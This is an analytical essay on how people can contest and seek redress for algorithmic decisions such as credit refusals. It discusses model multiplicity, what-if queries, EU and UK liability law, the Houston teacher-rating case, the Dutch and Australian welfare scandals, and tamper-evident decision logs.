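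Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. Under the same rule, Ana's bank would approve her because at least one of the 100 models does. This removes the arbitrariness, but the bank would approve more people with every extra model it trained. The rule also has a drawback in prisons, because it can only lower risk ratings, and outside auditors had already found that RisCanvi misses many people who go on to reoffend.

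When a loan officer makes the final decision, disagreement between models matters only if a different score would have changed that decision. Researchers have seldom tested this outside the laboratory, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

### Wrong records and new evidence

Ana has a much stronger case if the bank's data about her are false. Suppose the bank's record still lists a large debt that she paid off two years ago. She proves this with a letter from the old lender, and the bank reruns the model with the true figure. The model now gives her a score of 0.62, above the pass mark, so her challenge succeeds.

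Freiesleben and colleagues prove this on the assumption that the model is correct. The bank would find that assumption hard to deny, because if it argued that its own model was unreliable, it would have no basis for refusing her.

Correcting a false record doesn't always reverse the decision. When the bank removed only the missed payment from Ana's file, her score rose to 0.42, so she would be entitled to a correction but still wouldn't get the loan. She can't tell from the record alone whether correcting it would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have what-if access, which would let them submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see what the model would predict.

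The remaining kind of evidence consists of facts that the model did not use. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and handwritten notes. They call such facts overruling evidence if considering them would change the epistemically correct decision. Ana, for example, might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month.

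Of 1,000 hypothetical applicants who score 0.20, 200 would repay, so a bank that refuses them all makes 200 mistakes. In this example, 100 of the applicants have a contract like Ana's, and 70 of those 100 would repay.

| | Would repay | Would default | Best decision | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a new contract | 70 | 30 | Approve | 30 |
| 900 without one | 130 | 770 | Refuse | 130 |

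The total falls from 200 mistakes to 160. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that, with ideal models, extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The result holds for a pass mark of 0.50 but not in general. With a pass mark of 0.86, a bank would approve 1,000 people who each have a 0.87 chance of repaying, and about 130 would default. If new evidence splits them into 500 people at 0.99 and 500 at 0.75, the bank refuses the second group and makes about 380 mistakes. These mistakes cost the bank less, since most are refusals of people who would have repaid, but those people are worse off.

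In practice, the bank has no model of how much a new contract matters, so Ana has to persuade a loan officer that it raises her chance of repaying above the pass mark. The officer has to bear in mind that applicants submit only the evidence that helps them. Persuading the officer is the closest Ana can get to showing that the refusal was normatively wrong, because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never received.

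Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all of this. Their argument is most convincing for false data and new evidence, since people can already see their data and state their view. It is boldest for predictive multiplicity, where they derive the entitlement mainly from a recital about minimising errors.

### Letting Ana question the model

Huang and Grote also want to let people choose their own counterfactuals and test several of them. Ana might use four queries like this:

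| Change to her application | Score | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the missed payment | 0.42 | Ask for a correction, but not yet for the loan |
| Replace the recorded debt with the true figure | 0.62 | Prove the true figure and demand the loan |
| Make her ten years older | 0.21 | Drop her suspicion that the model penalised her for being young |
| Add a year in her current job | 0.27 | Nothing, if she wants to contest the refusal |

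If Ana chooses the counterfactuals, the bank can't hide a mistake by picking a convenient one. She also knows things about herself that the bank doesn't, but she may not know which of them matter. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing case workers, who would know the model, the law and earlier disputes. A case worker might tell Ana to use a query on the debt before trying her age.

Queries can't reveal everything. If the model doesn't use sex as an input, Ana can't vary it in a query, even though the model may infer it from her occupation. The number of queries also has to be limited, because anyone who made enough of them might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Applicants could use the answers to game the system, and those who are already well off would probably be best at it. Employing case workers also costs money, and Huang and Grote leave open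 how much is acceptable.

The queries should cost a bank little, since they resemble its robustness tests. The case workers are a bigger commitment.

### Reasons a person can argue with

Numbers may be the wrong thing to give Ana. Łukasz Górski argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical account. Górski compares the bank to a judge, who has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them. A judge who relied on an expert witness can't merely report that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

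On this view, the bank would tell Ana which facts it relied on, which legal and contractual provisions it applied, and why those facts led to a refusal. Górski calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because the bank formally complies without telling the customer anything she can use. Górski describes earlier studies in which even lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of methods like LIME and SHAP.

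Schmude and colleagues found similar views in interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation and design. One said that a description of how a system works doesn't establish that a decision "is correct, accurate, and legit". The experts also doubted that individual challenges could fix a system whose underlying policy is unfair, and some preferred collective action. One warned that institutions which explained their decisions properly would be flooded with complaints.

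The comparison with a court is imperfect because Ana's refusal depends on a forecast, and a sensible paragraph about her debts doesn't make the forecast right. A judge's stated reasons, by contrast, are supposed to support the result by themselves, so an appeal court can overturn a judgment if those reasons are bad, whatever the judge was thinking. The bank would also have to check its reasons against the model. Even so, a justification would give Ana a stated policy, which a list of SHAP values can't. If the bank writes that it refuses people whose debts exceed their yearly income, she can dispute the figure, question the policy, or ask why the bank approved someone with larger debts.

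### The Houston teachers

A US court has considered what people need to challenge a score, and its answer was a way to check the calculation. Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers with SAS's EVAAS software, which compared their students' progress in standardised tests with the state average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated as ineffective. According to Education Week (2017), the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

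SAS treated its method as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which never checked the scores. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of their students, but the district admitted that they couldn't reproduce their scores from these. The union's expert had much more access and couldn't reproduce them either. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might change everyone else's scores.

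In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the claim that this violated the teachers' right to due process. The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but the appeals court held that this was not enough. The Houston judge thought the teachers' position was similar. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, but wrote that if a public body can't use a secret algorithm and also give people due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

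The teachers lost their other main argument, that EVAAS was too biased and volatile to be a rational way of judging them. The judge held that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that may produce only marginal results. He also distinguished between calculating a score correctly and measuring good teaching. The due process claim concerned only the calculation.

So the judge tolerated a tool of doubtful accuracy, but not one whose results nobody could check. Better evidence of overall accuracy would have answered the teachers' unsuccessful claim, but probably not the one that survived. A certificate from an independent tester is like the description of the laboratory's methods, which did not enable the controllers to test their own samples.

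The case is a limited precedent. The judge only allowed the claim to proceed, and the parties settled before a trial. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended Houston's use of these scores to dismiss teachers, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. The constitutional right also protects people only against public bodies, so Ana couldn't use it against a private bank.

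### What a reliability rule could require

A legislature that preferred reliability requirements could still write some of these remedies into them.

| What would help Ana | Could a reliability rule require it? |
|---|---|
| The number of equally good models that would approve her | Yes, as a test result for each applicant |
| A correct record | Partly. The bank can test how well it matches records to people, but may need Ana to recognise a debt that isn't hers |
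| Answers to her what-if queries | Yes, if the rule lets her choose the queries |
| A review of new evidence | Not through testing. Someone at the bank must have the authority to change the decision |
| A justification she can dispute | No. It has to connect her facts to the bank's policy |

The report on equally good models fits most easily into a reliability requirement. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes several measures a bank could calculate for each person. One is the share of pairs of models that disagree. If 30 models approve Ana's application and 70 refuse it, 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, or about 42%. Another is the gap between the lowest and highest probabilities the models give her. A third is how often models disagree about slightly altered versions of her application, which is close to an ordinary robustness test.

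A rule could require a loan officer to review every application on which the models strongly disagree before the bank refuses it, so Ana would benefit without having to complain. But to catch a false debt that all the models used as input, the bank would have to show her the data it used, so the rule would require disclosure about her individual case as well as proof that the system works.

Challenges would also give the bank evidence about reliability that it can't get from its repayment records. If 500 refused applicants ask for a review and 100 prove that a recorded debt was false, the bank has found 100 faulty records and can look for a common cause. Applicants who ask for a review aren't a random sample, so the bank couldn't conclude that a fifth of all refusals rest on false data, but it could check a random sample of the other refusals for the same fault.

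## Who answers for the harm when a tested system cannot be explained?

If Ana's bank finds that it refused 100 people because of debts that weren't theirs, it can correct the records and reconsider the loans. That doesn't repay what those people lost in the meantime, such as the deposit on a flat or the extra interest on a loan from another lender. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article for the privacy association IAPP, Piernot separates the question of which organisation had the legal duty in such cases from the question of whether anyone can reconstruct how the decision was made. Piernot thinks EU law is getting better at answering the first question, but the organisation with the duty often doesn't hold the evidence.

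### How a passed test can leave nobody to blame

Suppose the bank buys software that matches credit records to applicants. The supplier checked 30,000 applications and found no mix-ups, so the true error rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. The bank handles 100,000 applications a year, so up to ten people a year may still be matched with a stranger's debts, as Ana was.

A negligence claim generally succeeds only if the defendant took less care than a reasonable firm would have. The supplier ran a proper test, the bank bought a tested product, and the loan officer followed the procedure, so all three can cite the same test as evidence of their care. Nobody therefore owes anything to Ana, one of the applicants who suffered a loss, even though everyone could foresee that a few would.

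When a system can't be explained, the person it harmed has a harder time holding the supplier responsible. If she could show, for example, that the software ignored dates of birth, she could argue that a careful supplier would have noticed. If she can't show the cause, she can only point to the error, and the test result already allowed for some errors.

Under strict liability, a supplier pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. If each mix-up costs its victim €2,000 and there are ten a year, the supplier has to pay €20,000 a year or find a cheaper way to prevent them. It then has a reason to look for the cause even if no court asks it to. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want strict liability alongside validation, which makes sense because developers could otherwise use their test results to avoid liability.

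The cause of a failure still matters somewhat under EU product liability law, because a claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning that it didn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. A supplier could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a lower failure rate than the one it published. But the CJEU held in 2015 that a pacemaker could count as defective because it belonged to a group with an abnormally high risk of failure, without proof that the particular device was faulty. A poor test record can therefore help a claimant show a defect without explaining the individual failure.

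### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. It will apply to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules will still cover older products.

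An app that calculates insulin doses might recommend too much to a patient, who then ends up in hospital. Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains that she must still prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

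Article 10 then gives her several ways to avoid proving the defect directly. The court must presume that the app was defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered;
- she shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm;
- she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If the claimant establishes the defect, and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume causation. A further presumption matters most for opaque AI. If she faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical complexity, she only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and say that she should not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof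 is too difficult.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show, for example, that she entered her weight incorrectly.

Statistics may be enough to make a defect or causal link likely. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 users of the app go to hospital with low blood sugar each year, compared with 2 in 1,000 similar patients who don't use it. Then about three in every five of these admissions wouldn't have happened without the app:

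(5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 60%

The patient can argue on this basis that the app probably caused her admission, though nobody can say why it recommended the wrong dose. The estimate depends on how similar the two groups are, and courts differ in how much weight they give to statistics alone. If every hospitalised user won damages, the maker would also pay for the two in five admissions that the app didn't cause.

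The maker of an opaque system can still avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect using the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. The maker's own ignorance isn't enough, because the test is based on the most advanced knowledge available. Countries may remove this defence under certain conditions.

### Why Ana can't use the directive

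The directive compensates individuals for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data that people use only for work. Under the recitals, pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. A wrongful refusal of credit normally causes harm of this kind, so the strongest presumptions in EU law don't apply to Ana's case.

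In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation. It would have applied to claims based on fault and covered any kind of loss that national law compensates. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

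Ana can still rely on national law, discrimination law or the GDPR. Article 82 of the GDPR requires a firm that breaks the regulation to compensate people for the resulting harm, unless the firm proves it was in no way responsible. If the bank put a stranger's debt on her file, she has a good argument that it broke its duty to keep accurate data. If her data was correct and the model merely underestimated her creditworthiness, a breach is much harder to identify.

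The UK may move in a similar direction to the EU. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027, proposes treating AI systems as products, introducing a rebuttable presumption of defect, and sharing the risk where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The proposals mention psychiatric harm, property and data, but not refusals of credit.

### Does a fair trial require explanations?

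Grozdanovski (2024) argues in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* that presumptions and disclosure aren't enough. The paper examines the two EU proposals as they stood before the Commission withdrew one of them, and finds that their rules on evidence mainly help courts and litigants check whether a defendant complied with standards such as the AI Act. But people who claim an AI system harmed them want to know why anyone should regard its output as accurate, and experts want to know how it works.

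The argument rests on the right to a fair trial. Each side must have access to a court, a reasonably equal chance to present its case, and a chance to respond to the other side's evidence. If Ana receives 500 pages of test reports, she can check whether the bank followed its procedures, but she can't say much about why the model refused her. Grozdanovski concludes that a fair trial also requires post hoc explanations of how the system works and why it made the harmful decision.

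Supporters of presumptions can reply that Ana doesn't need to understand the model if the law already assumes what an explanation would have helped her prove. Presumptions also put the burden of opacity on the firm that chose an opaque model. A firm that worries about losing can use an interpretable model or keep better records, and either costs it less than investigating the system would cost a claimant.

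The reply is convincing where the only question is who should pay. It is less convincing when applied to defendants, whose rights Grozdanovski also considers. A firm that can't explain its own model may be unable to rebut a presumption, and may then have to pay for harm it didn't cause. That seems an acceptable consequence of selling an opaque product, but it shows that explanations are still useful to whichever side has to prove something.

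Presumptions also can't help a criminal defendant whom software puts at a disadvantage. Grozdanovski discusses two American cases. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence although the judge had seen a risk score from a company that kept its method secret. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered that lawyers for Corey Pickett, who was charged with murder, be given access to the source code of a DNA program. They wanted the code to challenge the program's reliability, so even a dispute about reliability can require looking inside the system.

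### Two welfare scandals

Official inquiries into two public-sector failures allow a rough comparison of explanation, accuracy testing and legal review.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authority had followed an all-or-nothing rule. A family that received €10,000 in benefits, but could document only €900 of the €1,000 it should have paid towards childcare itself, could owe the whole €10,000. The committee found that basic principles of the rule of law had been violated, and blamed the government, parliament and the administrative courts.

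The Dutch tax authority also used a self-learning model to select applications for checks. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk indicator, which it ruled discriminatory. A list of the model's inputs would have exposed the problem. A test that compared false alarms for Dutch and other applicants could also have exposed it. But a test of overall accuracy might have made the model look good, because many of the families it flagged had incomplete paperwork.

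Officials already understood the all-or-nothing rule, so neither check would have revealed much about it. Legal review did reveal a serious problem in March 2017, when Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice. The highest administrative court kept approving the rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed repayments in proportion to the missing amount.

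Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation that was easy to understand. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights without work.

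In 2021, a federal judge estimated that Australia's Robodebt scheme had made about A$1.76 billion in unlawful claims against some 433,000 people. The royal commission into the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report.

Many recipients could have spotted the mistake more easily if each letter had said plainly that the government assumed they earned the same amount every fortnight, though they might still have struggled to find payslips from years earlier. Officials could probably have found the fault within weeks by checking a few hundred debts against actual payslips. But government lawyers had already warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials still presented the plan to ministers as needing no new legislation. From 2017, the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that an average could not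 by itself prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and the rulings stayed unpublished while the scheme continued.

Legal review therefore gave an early warning in both countries, but both agencies carried on. These cases are weak evidence about opaque models, since simple rules caused most of the harm. But they count against the idea that an interpretable system is safe because people can understand it. The royal commission recommended that agencies explain in plain language how they use automation and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Publishing the averaging rule in 2015 would have let outside lawyers criticise it before the first letters went out.

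### What the UK's human rights committee found

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of British MPs and peers, also has major concerns about public bodies in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee found that people often don't know that an AI system affects them, and that when a system is opaque, it is unclear why it produced a result. The problems it lists with current protections include difficulty identifying the cause of a harm, uncertain liability and a lack of effective remedies.

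The committee also thinks UK law focuses on the wrong firms. The law mostly applies when an organisation uses an AI system, so developers can pass liability on to customers who have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risk. The committee expects this to allow preventable harm, according to So (2026) in *Human rights committee urges UK government to introduce new AI legislation*.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommends a dedicated AI bill with both kinds of requirement. High-risk systems would need approval before use, and every firm in the supply chain would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) also quotes a proposed duty to give a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". This would tell Ana that a model scored her application, but not necessarily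 why she got 0.20. The committee's summary of its report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that having a human in the process doesn't by itself amount to meaningful human involvement.

The government has taken a more relaxed view. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026) records a minister's statement in March 2026 that the UK already complies with its human rights obligations, including through the Human Rights Act. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the AI minister pointed to programmes for adapting regulation over time. The government's formal reply to the committee was due by 14 November. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, complains that none had appeared. Another parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has since included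 liability and redress in its list of ten gaps in AI regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

### What records can show without explaining the model

A good log can often identify who made a mistake even if nobody understands the model, much as recorded data help crash investigators. For Ana's application, the bank would need to keep:

- the data it received, with their source and the time they arrived;
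- the exact version of the model and its settings;
- the score, the pass mark and any rules the bank applied afterwards;
- what the loan officer saw and did.

With these records and a saved copy of the model, an expert can rerun her application and trace the error.

| What the records show | Who probably has to answer |
|---|---|
| The credit agency sent another person's missed payment under Ana's name | The agency |
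| The agency sent the right records, but the matching software mixed them up | The software supplier, and perhaps the bank |
| The score was above the pass mark, but a faulty update reversed the result | Whoever made or approved the update |
| The officer ignored a warning that the names didn't match | The bank |
| Every part worked as designed, and the forecast still seems wrong | Unclear without further study of the model |

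The case in the last row requires an explanation, or at least a closer look at the model's validation. In the other cases, a record of what happened helps Ana more than a list of SHAP values.

Ordinary logs often fall short of this. Piernot reports that firms commonly record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, thresholds, retrieved documents or later processing. The supplier may also update or replace the model. If Ana's bank used a language model that its supplier has since withdrawn, it may be impossible to rerun her case.

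A firm could also alter its logs after a complaint. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes a signed record for every credit decision, containing the inputs, the prediction, an account of the reasons, and the policy version. Software calculates a digest of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. It combines these digests in groups of 32 and repeats the process on the results until a single code remains. Three levels are enough for 10,000 decisions, because 32³ is 32,768. If an outside body holds the final code, the bank can't change Ana's record later without an auditor noticing.

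The method takes little computing time. The prototype produced 10,000 records in about an eighth of a second on one processor thread, though Kareem and Çeliktaş tested it mainly on invented applicants. But it protects a false entry as well as a true one, so it depends on the bank recording the truth in the first place. The explanation in the record can also miss discrimination. In one test, Kareem and Çeliktaş built direct sex discrimination into the data, and their measure of it was 0.430. When they left the link between sex and the decision out of the bank's declared assumptions, the measure fell to 0.012.

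From December 2027, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, although banks follow the record-keeping rules in financial law. Six months may be too short for a lawsuit, because the Product Liability Directive usually gives people three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Under the directive's recitals, a product that lacks the logging tools required by law can be presumed defective, which discourages makers from leaving out logs altogether.

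When several firms contribute to one decision, each may hold only part of the record. The credit agency knows what it sent, the software supplier knows which version ran, and the bank knows what the officer did. For harms covered by the Product Liability Directive, a claimant can recover the full amount from any liable firm, and the firms can then divide the cost among themselves. That rule doesn't help Ana, whose application the bank refused. Lawmakers could help her by making the bank responsible for collecting the whole record. The bank would then have a strong reason to avoid suppliers that won't hand over their part.
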